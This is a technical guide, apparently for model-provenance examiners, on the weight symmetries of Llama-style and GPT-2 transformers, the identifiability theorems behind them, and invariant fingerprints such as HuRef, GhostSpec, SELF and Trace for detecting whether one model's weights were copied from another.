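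The two signs in a rotary pair have to agree, because flipping both is a half turn, which commutes with every other turn in the plane, while flipping only one is a reflection, which generally does not. A head of width 128 therefore has 2⁶⁴ valid sign patterns instead of 2¹²⁸, and in grouped-query attention all the heads in a group share one pattern.

The gains can still be rescaled in some ways. Doubling both query gains in a RoPE pair and halving both matching key gains leaves the attention scores the same, because scaling both dimensions of a pair equally commutes with RoPE's rotation.

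### LayerNorm and the all-ones direction

GPT-2 and many other older models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean from every channel and then, like RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square of the result. Most versions also have learned gains and biases.

Subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation Q commutes with this step only if it keeps the all-ones vector on its own line. Since Q also preserves length, it must send that vector to itself or its negative.

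Reordering the channels passes this test because it leaves the all-ones vector unchanged, but flipping the sign of a single channel fails. For example, with two channels, LayerNorm turns (3, 1) into (1, −1) before applying the gains and biases. Flipping the second sign gives (1, 1), which LayerNorm can never produce at that stage because its output always has mean zero. This is why Sweeney's sign flips changed GPT-2's scores so much.

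Most rotations close to the identity also fail the test, but the space of valid rotations is still large. These are the rotations of the remaining d − 1 dimensions, and they form a space of (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 dimensions. At a width of 4,096, that space has 8,382,465 dimensions, only 4,095 fewer than for RMSNorm.

The full rotation becomes available again if someone converts the model to RMSNorm, as Ashkboos and colleagues do in *SliceGPT*. The conversion moves the subtraction of the mean into the weights:

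1. Subtract the mean from each embedding vector, including position embeddings if the model has them.
2. Subtract the mean from each column of every matrix that writes to the residual stream (W_O and D), and from any bias added with it.
3. Replace each LayerNorm with an RMSNorm.
4. Fold the gains into the matrices that read from the stream, and the normalization biases into the biases of those layers.

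After the first two steps, everything added to the stream has mean zero, so the stream always does too. LayerNorm then has no mean to subtract and gives the same result as RMSNorm. The output has not changed, and the proof for RMSNorm now applies to any rotation. Tran and colleagues also note that the rotation strictly requires RMSNorm, and that a LayerNorm model has to be rewritten first.

A LayerNorm model that has been converted to RMSNorm and rotated generally no longer works with LayerNorm code, which would subtract the wrong direction. The kind of normalization in a file therefore doesn't show whether its source used LayerNorm. The conversion can be detected, at least until further training blurs the evidence, because the embeddings and writing matrices have no component along the direction to which the rotation sent the all-ones vector. An examiner can apply the same conversion to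 a LayerNorm model before comparing it with an RMSNorm model.

### What gating allows

Any reordering of the neurons in a gated MLP, D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)), applies to G, U and D alike. Zhang and Goldstein therefore expect the three matrices to give the same permutation when an examiner matches each one separately. A disagreement suggests that noise or chance produced the match.

The nonlinearity σ already rules out a general rotation of the neurons, but Bento and Seabra point out that the entry-by-entry product would rule one out even without σ. For example, the entry-by-entry product of (1, 1) with itself is (1, 1), and a quarter turn takes that product to (−1, 1). Turning both inputs first gives (−1, 1) times (−1, 1), which is (1, 1).

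G can't be rescaled the way U can be rescaled against D, because the gate passes through σ. In Llama models, σ is the SiLU function, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). SiLU turns 1 into about 0.73 and 2 into about 1.76, so doubling the input multiplies the output by about 2.4. It turns −1 into about −0.27 and −2 into about −0.24, so here doubling the input makes the output smaller in size. No single correction to D or U can therefore undo a rescaling of G for all inputs.

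The two-neuron example has no gate and uses the older ReLU function. Doubling ReLU's input doubles its output, so one can double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weight without changing the network's output. Any positive factor works, but a negative one would switch the neuron on where it used to be off. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists which networks allow this rescaling and excludes those that use GELU, the smooth function in GPT-2's MLPs. One can therefore reorder GPT-2's neurons, but not rescale them, without changing the network's output.

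Rescaling preserves the output but can affect later training. When one matrix is scaled up and its partner down, the first gets smaller gradients and the second larger ones, and standard training methods don't correct for this. Kim rescaled pairs of matrices in a partly trained model of 123.8 million parameters and then resumed training. The validation loss barely changed at the restart, but the final perplexity was 3.78 higher than in an unaltered run. If a model was trained further after rescaling, undoing it won't recover exactly the weights that training would have produced without the rescaling.

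### Permitted changes in a Llama-style model

The table covers a model with RMSNorm, RoPE, grouped-query attention and a gated MLP with SiLU. If every query head has its own key and value heads, each group contains one query head.

| Component | Permitted change | What has to change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Any rotation, once the gains are folded | Embeddings, output matrix, and all reading and writing matrices in every layer |
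| Normalization gains | Any non-zero factor per channel | Matching columns of the matrices that read the normalized stream |
| Order of attention heads | Reordering of whole groups, and of query heads within a group | All weights that belong to the heads that move |
| Query-key basis | One non-zero complex number per rotary pair | All query heads in the group and their shared key head |
| Query-key basis, with query-key normalization | A flip of both signs in a rotary pair | All query heads in the group and their shared key head |
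| Query and key scale, with query-key normalization | Any positive factor per head | Nothing |
| Query-key normalization gains | Any non-zero factor per rotary pair | Query gains multiplied and key gains divided by the same factor |
| Value-output basis | Any invertible matrix per value head | Output weights of all query heads in the group |
| Order of MLP neurons | Any permutation in each layer | Rows of G and U, and columns of D |
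| Scale of an MLP neuron's row in U | Any non-zero factor | Matching column of D |
| Scale of an MLP neuron's row in G | None | – |

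## Check whether the list of changes is complete

Every change in the table above preserves a model's output, but other changes might too. Whether a network's function determines its weights is called the identifiability question. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, ask whether the function determines the architecture, weights and biases together. Because of symmetries, different weights can compute the same function, so it is more useful for an examiner to ask whether two models with the same architecture and function must have weights that differ by one of the listed changes.

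If the list is complete, no other change can disguise a copy without altering its output. An examiner who could search all the listed changes could then reverse any disguise that preserves the output, without knowing how someone made it. If the list is incomplete, two files could compute the same function and still look unrelated after every permitted permutation, rotation and rescaling.

### Networks of tanh neurons

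The first theorems concern networks whose neurons apply tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together leaves the output unchanged. Sussmann (1992) proved that in a network with one hidden layer, these flips and reorderings of the neurons are the only weight changes that preserve the output, provided that no neuron has zero outgoing weights, none gives a constant output, and no two compute the same function up to sign. A network with two hidden neurons and one output that meets these conditions has exactly 2! × 2² = 8 equivalent weight settings. Albertini and Sontag (1993), in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, proved a similar result for networks with feedback, whose neurons influence one another continuously over time.

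*Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (Fefferman, 1994) extended the result to networks of any depth, where the function determines even the number of layers and their widths. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel) outlines the proof, which treats the network's input t as a complex number. The function tanh(z/2) has poles, points where it becomes infinite, at the odd multiples of πi. A first-layer neuron tanh((ωt + θ)/2), with weight ω and bias θ, therefore has evenly spaced poles.

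With ω = 2 and θ = 1, the poles are πi apart and all have real part −0.5. Their spacing gives the size of the weight, and their position then gives the bias. The sign flip, which gives ω = −2 and θ = −1, leaves the poles unchanged. In deeper layers, poles accumulate around each pole of the previous layer, so the number of levels of clustering gives the network's depth.

The theorem requires all weights and biases to be non-zero, and the biases within a layer to differ in absolute value. The ratio of two weights that leave the same neuron must also not equal a fraction whose denominator is at most 100 times the layer's width. Without a condition like this, two sets of poles could merge into one, just as the odd and even integers together make up all the integers. Weights drawn at random meet these conditions with probability one. But Llama 2 has no biases, so the theorem would not apply to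 its layers even if they used tanh.

### ReLU networks and a hidden symmetry

A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of its input space, and a neuron switches on or off at the boundaries between them. A first-layer neuron's boundary is flat, but a deeper neuron's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's, so the bends give information about which neurons feed into which.

Phuong and Lampert (2020) used this geometry to study networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. They proved that every such architecture, apart from some very narrow ones, has weight settings for which only reordering and positive rescaling preserve the function. Rolnick and Kording (2020) showed how to reconstruct a ReLU network's weights from its outputs, up to the same two changes, if the boundaries of connected neurons cross. Someone could use this method to get matching weights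 without access to the original file, though reconstructing a large language model this way is far harder.

Phuong and Lampert proved that some weight settings have no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling neurons, which is weaker than proving it for nearly all settings. Other settings do have more. Suppose a first layer of ReLU neurons outputs two numbers, a and b, which can't be negative. The second layer computes ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + 2b), and the network adds them. Neither sum can be negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged and the network outputs 2a + 3b. Replacing the second-layer neurons with ReLU(1.5a + b) and ReLU(0.5a + 2b) gives the same output, although no reordering or rescaling turns the first pair into the second.

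Small adjustments to the weights do not remove this freedom, because the sums stay non-negative as long as the weights are positive, so an examiner can't dismiss it as a coincidence that random weights would avoid. SiLU, the function in Llama's MLPs, is not exactly linear over any range, which rules out this particular change. But it is nearly linear for large positive inputs, and turns 10 into 9.9995. The theorems on tanh and ReLU networks do not cover Llama's gated MLPs, which also widen the vector from 4,096 to 11,008 numbers.

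### Why attention heads cannot stand in for one another

For attention blocks, a theorem covers almost all weights. Without position encoding, a head's weights affect the output only through the products A = W_QᵀW_K and C = W_OW_V, which the changes of basis preserve.

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, compare two attention blocks that give the same output for every sequence of vectors, of every length. They assume that each head's query, key, value and output matrices have full rank (128 for a head of width 128), and that no two heads in a block have the same A. Then the blocks have the same number of heads, and each head in one block can be paired with a different head in the other that has the same A and C. When a matrix is written in two ways as a product of full-rank factors with the same inner width, the factors differ only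 by an invertible matrix and its inverse. The weights of paired heads therefore differ only by the two changes of basis on the list.

The proof depends on showing that heads with different A cannot cancel one another. Suppose the outputs of several such heads always add up to zero. Take a sequence with one token x and L copies of another token y. From the position of x, the share of a head's attention that goes to the copies of y is

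w = L / (L + exp(xᵀA(x − y))),

and the head's output is C(x + w(y − x)). When y equals x, each head outputs Cx, so the C matrices of all the heads must add up to zero. The Cx terms then cancel for any y, which leaves the condition that the terms wC(y − x) add up to zero.

If y moves away from x in a fixed direction z, so that y = x − tz, the exponent becomes t times s = xᵀAz. Since the heads have different A, we can choose x and z so that each head has a different s. Each head's share w then changes at a different rate as t grows. With L = 1, a head with s = 1 and a head with s = 2 have shares of 0.269 and 0.119 at t = 1, and 0.119 and 0.018 at t = 2. The first share is 2.3 times the second at t = 1 and 6.6 times the second at t = 2, so no fixed nonzero multiples of the two could cancel at both points. The same reasoning for many heads shows that every Cz must be zero, and repeating it for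 enough directions z shows that every C must be zero.

The theorem needs sequences of different lengths because one copy of y is not always enough. With L = 1, the shares for s and −s always add up to one, so two pairs of opposite heads could cancel. Using more copies of y prevents this cancellation.

Tran, Vo and colleagues compare two blocks by adding up the heads of both, with the sign of the second block's outputs reversed. The sum is always zero, so for any given A, the heads with that A must have the same total C in both blocks. If no two heads in the same block share an A, each head matches exactly one head in the other block.

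With RoPE, each head has a family of matrices W_QᵀR_kW_K, one for each distance k between two tokens. Tran, Bui and colleagues prove a theorem that leaves only the reduced query-key freedom described above, the order of the heads and the choice of value-output basis. The theorem again requires full-rank weights, and none of the matrices in a family may be zero. Two heads count as different if their families differ at even one distance. At distance zero, only the symmetric part of the matrix matters, because only that part affects a token's score with itself.

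In the proof, multiplying out the softmax denominators turns the equation into a long sum of exponentials with polynomial exponents. Exponentials whose exponents differ by more than a constant can't cancel each other, so the rest of the proof consists of finding which exponents can match.

Both papers define attention without the causal mask that stops a language model's tokens from attending to later ones. This omission doesn't affect the proof without RoPE if x comes last, since the last token can attend to all the others. The theorems also apply to grouped-query attention, because it is the special case in which several heads have the same key and value matrices. They do not cover query-key normalization.

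### The gap between one block and a whole model

No one has proved a similar theorem for a complete transformer. Tran, Vo and colleagues also describe symmetries of a block with both attention and an MLP, but say their list omits some rescalings and sign flips. They leave the full list to future work. Tran, Bui and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no complete characterization of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

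The attention theorems assume that one can feed any vectors into a block and observe its output directly. But a block in the middle of a model receives only the vectors that earlier layers produce, and later layers transform its output before it can be observed. Even the first layer receives only combinations of a finite set of embeddings, 32,000 in Llama 2. Two models could in principle divide the same computation differently among their layers and still agree on every output, so proving that each block is identifiable on its own does not prove that the whole model is.

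This gap affects negative findings more than positive ones. If an examiner finds a rotation that makes two models' weights agree closely throughout, the match is evidence of a shared origin whether or not the list is complete. If no listed change produces a match, an unknown exact disguise is still possible in theory.

### Duplicate, dead and low-rank parts

The theorems exclude certain coincidences in the weights because these create extra freedom. Take a ReLU network with two identical neurons, both with incoming weights (2, 1), and outgoing weights 3 and −1. Its output is

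3·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) = 2·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂).

When two hidden neurons are identical, each with incoming weights (2, 1), only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so (3, −1), (1, 1) and (10, −8) all give the same network. No reordering or rescaling turns (3, −1) into (1, 1). Fefferman and Markel use this case to explain why their theorem needs conditions. Multiplying the outgoing weights by the matrix of incoming weights gives (4, 2) each time, so this invariant product still matches even when individual neurons can't be matched.

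The outgoing weights could also be (2, 0). Nothing then uses the second neuron's output, so its incoming weights can take any values. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* gives an algorithm for working out these extra changes in tanh networks with one hidden layer. Only a vanishingly small fraction of weight settings allow them.

Gated MLPs and attention heads have similar special cases:

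| Coincidence in the weights | What becomes free | What the output still determines |
|---|---|---|
| Two gated neurons have the same row of G | Any invertible mixing of their rows of U, reversed in their columns of D | The product of those columns and rows |
| A gated neuron's column of D is zero | Its rows of G and U | Nothing about those rows |
| Two heads have the same query-key product, at every distance if the model uses RoPE | How their combined value-output product divides between them | The sum of their value-output products |
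| A head's value-output product is zero | Its query and key weights | Nothing about those weights |
| Both query rows of a RoPE pair are zero | The two matching key rows | Nothing about those key rows |

The last row is an example of a low-rank part. In grouped-query attention, shared key weights can vary freely only if the coincidence holds for every query head that uses them.

Weights that start out random and go through ordinary training are unlikely to contain exact coincidences. However, pruning can set whole rows or columns to zero, and methods that enlarge a model often start by copying parts of it, so an examiner should look for zero and repeated rows before matching anything. Within one attention block, at least, two duplicate heads do not create any new freedom for the other heads, because the totals of C have to agree separately for each A. The examiner can therefore compare the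 duplicates through their sum and match the remaining heads one to one.

### When the functions are no longer equal

All these theorems require the two functions to be exactly equal. Rounding breaks this condition for a rotated copy stored in 16-bit format, and further training breaks it for every fine-tune. The theorems also do not guarantee that two models with nearly equal outputs have nearly equal weights after alignment. For example, a distilled student can nearly match its teacher's outputs with unrelated weights.

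This can happen when two neurons are nearly identical. Suppose the two neurons above have incoming weights (2, 1) and (2, 1.01) instead of identical ones. Changing their outgoing weights from (3, −1) to (1, 1) is a large change, but it now alters the output by only 0.02x₂ when both neurons are on.

The inputs that a layer receives can have the same effect. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, a neuron with incoming weights (2, 1) gives the same result as one with (3, 0), and you can tell them apart only by using inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies this for layers whose inputs fill only a few of the available dimensions. Researchers can prevent a network's neurons from being interchangeable, for example by fixing some weights at random values. The paper shows that even these networks can have large families of approximately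 equivalent solutions.

A fine-tuned model doesn't usually move far through such a family, since its weights stay close to its parent's. Some of the movement may not affect the output. The gradient never points along an exact continuous symmetry, but Morrow notes that optimizers with momentum can still push weights in those directions, and observed such updates in small training runs. An examiner should therefore expect some difference to remain after undoing a permutation or rotation, even for a true descendant.

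Someone willing to accept slightly worse outputs can also change the weights in ways that no identifiability theorem covers. An examiner can use the theorems to identify which changes to reverse among those that leave the outputs exactly the same, but needs measurements on models of known origin to judge how much similarity should remain after further training.

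## Measure what the changes leave untouched

An examiner who compares invariants does not have to undo a permutation or rotation first. Researchers have built several fingerprints from invariants. These fingerprints differ in which changes they withstand and how much information about the original weights they keep.

### Preparing the two models

The first step is to put both models in the same number format. A quantized file holds small integers and scale factors, which the examiner has to multiply together to get weights. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had to leave seven quantized models out of the direct weight comparison in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* because the stored formats did not match.

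The next step is to fold the normalization gains into the weights of both models. Suppose a head's query-key product W_QᵀW_K has rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), and the normalization layer before it has gains of 2 and 1. Folding multiplies the gains into both W_Q and W_K, so the product becomes ΓW_QᵀW_KΓ, where Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains, with rows (8, 0) and (0, 3). Without this step, the product would have singular values of 3 and 2 in an original file but 8 and 3 in a folded copy of it.

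Finally, the examiner should pair each query head with its key head. In Llama 2 70B, W_Q has 8,192 rows and W_K only 1,024, because eight query heads share each key head, so the two matrices cannot be multiplied directly. Repeating each key head once for every query head that uses it makes the row counts match. The layer's product is then the sum of the heads' products, which does not depend on the order of the heads. In models with query-key normalization, where the scale of each head's weights is arbitrary, the examiner should also rescale each head's product to a standard magnitude before adding them.

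### A two-by-two example

Let W_Q have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let W_K have rows (1, 0) and (0, 3). W_Q has singular values 2 and 1, and W_K has singular values 3 and 1. The product W_QᵀW_K has rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), so its singular values are 3 and 2.

Changing the basis with the matrix M, whose rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1), gives a new query matrix MW_Q with rows (2, 0) and (2, 1). The squares of its two singular values add up to 9, the sum of its squared entries, and multiply to 4, its squared determinant, so the squares are about 8.53 and 0.47. The singular values therefore change from 2 and 1 to about 2.92 and 0.68.

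The new key matrix M⁻ᵀW_K has rows (1, −3) and (0, 3), and its singular values have changed from 3 and 1 to 4.30 and 0.70. But the query-key product still has rows (2, 0) and (0, 3).

Rotary encoding rules out this particular M, but it still allows one rotary pair to be stretched more than another, so the singular values of W_Q alone can change in those models too. Rotating the residual stream by Q turns the product W_QᵀW_K into QW_QᵀW_KQᵀ, which also has the same singular values, although its entries differ.

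### Which features survive which changes

The table covers the embeddings and attention matrices, after folding the gains. "Moved scale" means multiplying one matrix of a pair by a positive number and dividing the other by it.

| Feature | Reordered stream | Rotated stream | New basis inside heads | Moved scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the raw matrices | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |
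| Singular values of one matrix | Same | Same | Change | Change |
| Singular values of the query-key product | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Singular values of the value-output product | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Inner products between token embeddings | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Standard deviation of one matrix | Same | Nearly the same | Changes | Changes |

The inner products between embeddings stay the same under all of these changes, because changes inside the heads do not affect the embeddings and a rotation Q cancels in (Qe₁)ᵀ(Qe₂) = e₁ᵀe₂. For example, the rotation used earlier turns the embeddings (5, 0) and (1, 2) into (3, 4) and (−1, 2), and both pairs have an inner product of 5. The examiner has to compare the same tokens in both models, and the test is of little use if someone has retrained the embeddings for a new vocabulary.

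Rotating a weight matrix barely changes the standard deviation of its entries if their mean stays close to zero. If the entries of an m-by-n matrix W have mean zero, their variance is the sum of their squares divided by mn. That sum equals the trace of WᵀW (the total of its diagonal entries). Rotating W to QW turns this into the trace of WᵀQᵀQW, which is the same because QᵀQ = I. The rotated entries may not have a mean of exactly zero. But if the entries of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix behave like random numbers, the new mean is typically about 1/4,096 of the standard deviation, and correcting for it changes the standard deviation by about three parts in 100 million.

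Rescaling every entry by a factor of c, however, multiplies the standard deviation by c. A change of basis inside an attention head generally alters the standard deviation too. In the two-by-two example, this change raised the sum of the query matrix's squared entries from 5 to 9.

### HuRef and the permutation tests

Besides the direct comparison of weight directions, *HuRef* has a second fingerprint built from invariants. For two tokens with embeddings e₁ and e₂, it computes

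e₁ᵀW_QᵀW_K e₂,

and does the same with the value-output product and with a product of MLP matrices. A rotation of the stream rotates the embeddings and the product together, so every one of these numbers stays the same. The method lists them for many pairs of tokens and takes the cosine similarity between the two models' lists.

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues tested both fingerprints on copies of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with reordered weights. They used the 16-bit bfloat16 format and repeated each reordering with three random seeds. A score of 1 means a perfect match with the unaltered model.

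| Reordered part | Direct comparison, Qwen2.5 7B | Direct comparison, Llama 3.1 8B | HuRef's invariants, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 0.590 | 0.372 | 1.000 |
| Attention channels | 0.555 | 0.775 | 1.000 |
| Residual stream channels | 0.474 | 0.043 | 1.000 |
| All three | 0.094 | 0.043 | 1.000 |

Direct scores fall only partway when some weights stay in place. For instance, reordering the stream does not move Qwen2.5's query, key and value biases, which may be why its score fell only to 0.474 while Llama's fell almost to zero. These tests used only permutations, so they are not evidence about rotations or rescaling.

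HuRef's invariants also distinguish most related ordinary models from unrelated ones. Tang and colleagues compared 14 source models with 56 candidates from the same seven families. Using a threshold of 0.5, they identified 92 of the 98 related pairs and flagged none of the 672 unrelated pairs, whose average score was 0.003.

The method is weakest after long further training. Llama 2 7B scored 0.994 against a fine-tune trained on 5 million tokens, 0.463 against Chinese-Llama-2, trained on 13 billion, and 0.018 against Code Llama, trained on 500 billion. The last score is close to what unrelated models get. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) quotes an earlier measurement of 0.255 for Code Llama with the same method, so details such as the choice of tokens and layers probably affect the score a good deal.

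Dependence on tokens also makes false accusations possible. Zhang, Xu and Zheng searched for tokens that would make two unrelated models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B, look alike. After 100 rounds, the similarity of the models' HuRef feature vectors had risen from 28% to 95%, with no change to either model. An examiner who uses HuRef should therefore fix the rule for choosing tokens before seeing any scores, and should not accept an accuser's list.

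### Comparing the spectra of products

Two later methods need no tokens because they use only the spectra of weight products, meaning their singular values or eigenvalues. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced GhostSpec, which computes the singular values of the query-key and value-output products in every layer. It keeps the largest ones, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and averages the squared differences between two models. If the models have different numbers of layers, GhostSpec first searches for the best match between their layers.

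A formula then turns the average difference into a score. With the published settings, two identical spectra score 0.9761 rather than 1. A second version of GhostSpec compares only how the average singular value changes from layer to layer.

The clearest evidence for using products of weight matrices comes from a test in which Wang and colleagues permuted and rescaled the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat. GhostSpec, which uses these products, gave the altered copy the maximum score, 0.9761. When the researchers instead used the singular values of the four attention matrices separately, the score fell to 0.2585, below the 0.85 threshold for calling two models related.

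Wang and colleagues also tested 55 pairs built around Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, including fine-tuned, pruned, merged and enlarged models. The main version reached an F1 score of 0.987 and the simpler one 0.973. F1 combines the share of related pairs that a method finds with the share of its positive results that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Both scores are best-case figures because the researchers chose each threshold to maximize F1 on the same pairs.

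They then applied the fixed thresholds to 12 new pairs with 3-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, and both versions classified all 12 correctly. The simpler version came close to misclassifying Qwen2.5 3B and the unrelated MiniMA 3B, giving them a score of 0.6097 against a threshold of 0.61. The main version gave the same pair 0.0000.

SELF, the method of Zhang, Xu and Zheng, also uses eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. The method multiplies the matrices in the other order, as W_QW_Kᵀ, which a change of basis turns into MW_QW_KᵀM⁻¹. This preserves the eigenvalues but can change the singular values. In the two-by-two example, W_QW_Kᵀ changes from rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) to rows (2, 0) and (−1, 3). Its eigenvalues are still 3 and 2, but its singular values become about 3.26 and 1.84.

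SELF fingerprints a model with the 256 largest singular values of W_QᵀW_K and the 256 largest eigenvalues of W_QW_Kᵀ from each of the first eight layers. It scales each list to length 1 and adds up the absolute differences between two models, so a small total means a close match. To test it, Zhang, Xu and Zheng changed the basis in the first eight layers of OPT 1.3B, a model without rotary encoding. The absolute changes to its query weights added up to 4.8 million, but the fingerprint changed by only 0.026.

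Known descendants of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B were at most 23.3 from their source, and ten unrelated models were at least 34.5 away. The most distant descendant was a version of Llama 2 pruned to 1.3 billion parameters. Code Llama, which HuRef's invariants missed, was at 12.7. The researchers set the threshold at 24 because it gave the highest accuracy on LeaFBench, 99.6%, so that accuracy is also a best case.

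SELF also matched three DeepSeek "distilled" models to the Qwen and Llama models named as their bases. These students started from Qwen and Llama weights, and SELF matched them to those weights rather than to the teacher's, so the result is consistent with the earlier finding that distillation leaves no trace in the weights.

Spectra survive fine-tuning because small changes to a matrix move its singular values only slightly. By Weyl's inequality, adding a matrix E moves each singular value by at most the largest singular value of E. Eigenvalues have no such guarantee, and for a small change the limit is multiplied by a sensitivity factor, which averaged between 21 and 35 in the first eight layers of Llama 2 7B and reached 931 for one eigenvalue. The eigenvalues still separated related from unrelated models better than the singular values did.

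The choice of layers mattered more. With the first eight layers, every unrelated pair was further apart than every related pair, by at least 11.3, but with the last eight, some unrelated pairs were closer than some related ones. Tang and colleagues used the last two layers for HuRef, which may partly explain its low score for Code Llama.

The two teams disagree about the value-output product. Adding it widened the gap between GhostSpec's average scores for related and unrelated models from 0.710 to 0.737, but narrowed SELF's margin from 11.3 to 7.7. SELF's margin compares the worst cases rather than averages, so the product may help with typical pairs and hurt with the hardest ones. An examiner who wants to avoid making a false accusation should give more weight to the worst cases.

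### One number per matrix

Other methods reduce each matrix to a single number. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) take the standard deviation of each query, key, value and output matrix in every layer, which gives four curves across the model's layers. After shifting and scaling each curve to have mean 0 and variance 1, they compute the correlation between two models' curves, which is 1 if the rescaled curves are identical.

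The curves of Llama 3.1 70B and Nvidia's fine-tune of it were almost identical. But in a comparison of twelve models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7, and those within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. This high background level matters for the method's best-known use, an accusation against Huawei. Yoon and colleagues describe the method as robust to rescaling, but standardizing a curve removes a factor only if all layers share it.

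Chen, Shang and Liu published a closely related fingerprint, "Trace", in *Who Built This Model?* (August 2026). It uses the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared singular values. For an m × n matrix with mean zero, this equals the standard deviation times √(mn), and a constant factor doesn't affect correlation. The two methods should therefore give nearly the same result for any one type of matrix. Trace also includes the three MLP matrices, which probably explains much of its better performance.

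Chen and colleagues sorted more than 110 pairs of models into three groups: models with independent origins, models of different sizes from the same series (such as Qwen2.5 3B and 7B), and models with a shared base. Trace scored the second group higher than the first, while older methods gave the two groups overlapping scores. Chen and colleagues treat this overlap as a weakness, but it can be an advantage for an examiner, because models of different sizes normally start from separate random weights and so have no shared origin. The second group's higher Trace scores show that a similar design and training recipe can raise a score without copying. Trace separated the second group perfectly from the third, where scores were close to 1.

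*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes the shape of a spectrum by an exponent. They square the singular values, take the larger half, and compute

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ₀),

where the λᵢ are the k values in the larger half and λ₀ is the next one down. The exponent depends only on ratios, so rescaling the whole matrix does not affect it, but a change of basis inside a head does. For the query matrix in the two-by-two example, it falls from 1.72 to 1.34.

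In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (October 2026), He, Chen and colleagues use only the MLP's gate matrix, G. They chose it because it worked better in tests than the U and D matrices, but there is also a mathematical reason to prefer it. Reordering the neurons or rotating the stream doesn't change G's singular values, and because of the SiLU function, rescaling G's rows would change the model's output. After gain folding, G's spectrum therefore stays the same under every change in the table for Llama-style models.

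He et al. take the 128 largest singular values of each gate matrix and compute roughly how many directions share the total stretch. They average the results within eight groups of neighboring layers, giving eight numbers per model. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their eight numbers.

On a first set of 29 pairs, all 15 related pairs scored at least 0.91 and all 14 unrelated pairs scored at most 0.23. The results were worse on a larger set of 120 pairs. With 64 singular values per matrix and a threshold of 0.9, He and colleagues found 27 of the 30 related pairs but also flagged 4 of the 90 unrelated ones. If the eight numbers were independent random draws, unrelated models would reach 0.9 only about once in 3,000 pairs. The four errors suggest that the spectra of unrelated models can follow similar patterns from layer to layer, though the larger set contains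 only 25 models, so the errors may come from the same few model families.

### How much an invariant discards

These fingerprints differ enormously in size. The table gives the number of values each one keeps for a model shaped like Llama 2 7B.

| Method | What it keeps | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| HuRef's invariants, as Tang and colleagues used them | Three products for all pairs of 4,096 tokens, in two layers | About 100 million |
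| GhostSpec | Singular values of two products in each layer | At most 262,144 |
| SELF | Singular values and eigenvalues in eight layers | 4,096 |
| Trace, from Chen and colleagues | One number for each of seven matrices per layer | 224 |
| Standard deviations, from Yoon and colleagues | One number for each of four matrices per layer | 128 |
| Gate spectra, from He and colleagues | One number for each of eight groups of layers | 8 |

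A small fingerprint takes little storage and is quick to compare. GhostSpec takes about two minutes to process an 8-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card, and then less than a second per comparison. But the less information a fingerprint keeps, the more easily two unrelated models can match by chance or because their developers made similar choices.

HuRef keeps the most information and gives unrelated models scores near zero, but it fails to identify some heavily retrained descendants. Summaries of the spectrum change less during training, partly because they leave out the directions in which a matrix stretches. Chen and colleagues measured those directions separately. Trace gave Qwen3 4B and its "Thinking" version a score of 0.999, while the directions that had turned most scored only 0.184. Since a rotation can also turn these directions, measuring them is useful only after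 alignment.

Comparisons of activations, the vectors a model computes as it runs, can have the same problem. Centered kernel alignment, a common similarity measure for activations, is unaffected by rotation. Tang and colleagues applied it, with a correction for a known statistical bias, to seven independently trained models, and every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B scored as more similar to the unrelated Qwen2.5 7B (0.685) than to its own fine-tune (0.674).

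An invariant designed for one set of changes can fail under others, and none of these fingerprints stays exactly constant under further training or edits that slightly alter the output, so an examiner should compute several features with different weaknesses. If the product spectra match but the singular values of W_Q and W_K do not, a change of basis inside the heads is a likely explanation. If the singular values match but the raw entries do not, the next step is to look for a rotation or permutation that aligns them.

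## Undo a rotation of the residual stream

Rotating the residual stream by a matrix Q changes every input weight of every neuron. If g is a neuron's row of the gate matrix G, the rotated model stores gQᵀ instead. For a random rotation of 4,096 channels, the cosine similarity between g and gQᵀ is usually within 0.03 of zero, so a search for matching neurons fails even if the rotated model is otherwise an exact copy. The formula that Theus and colleagues use to match neurons contains the rotation, so an examiner needs to estimate the rotation first.

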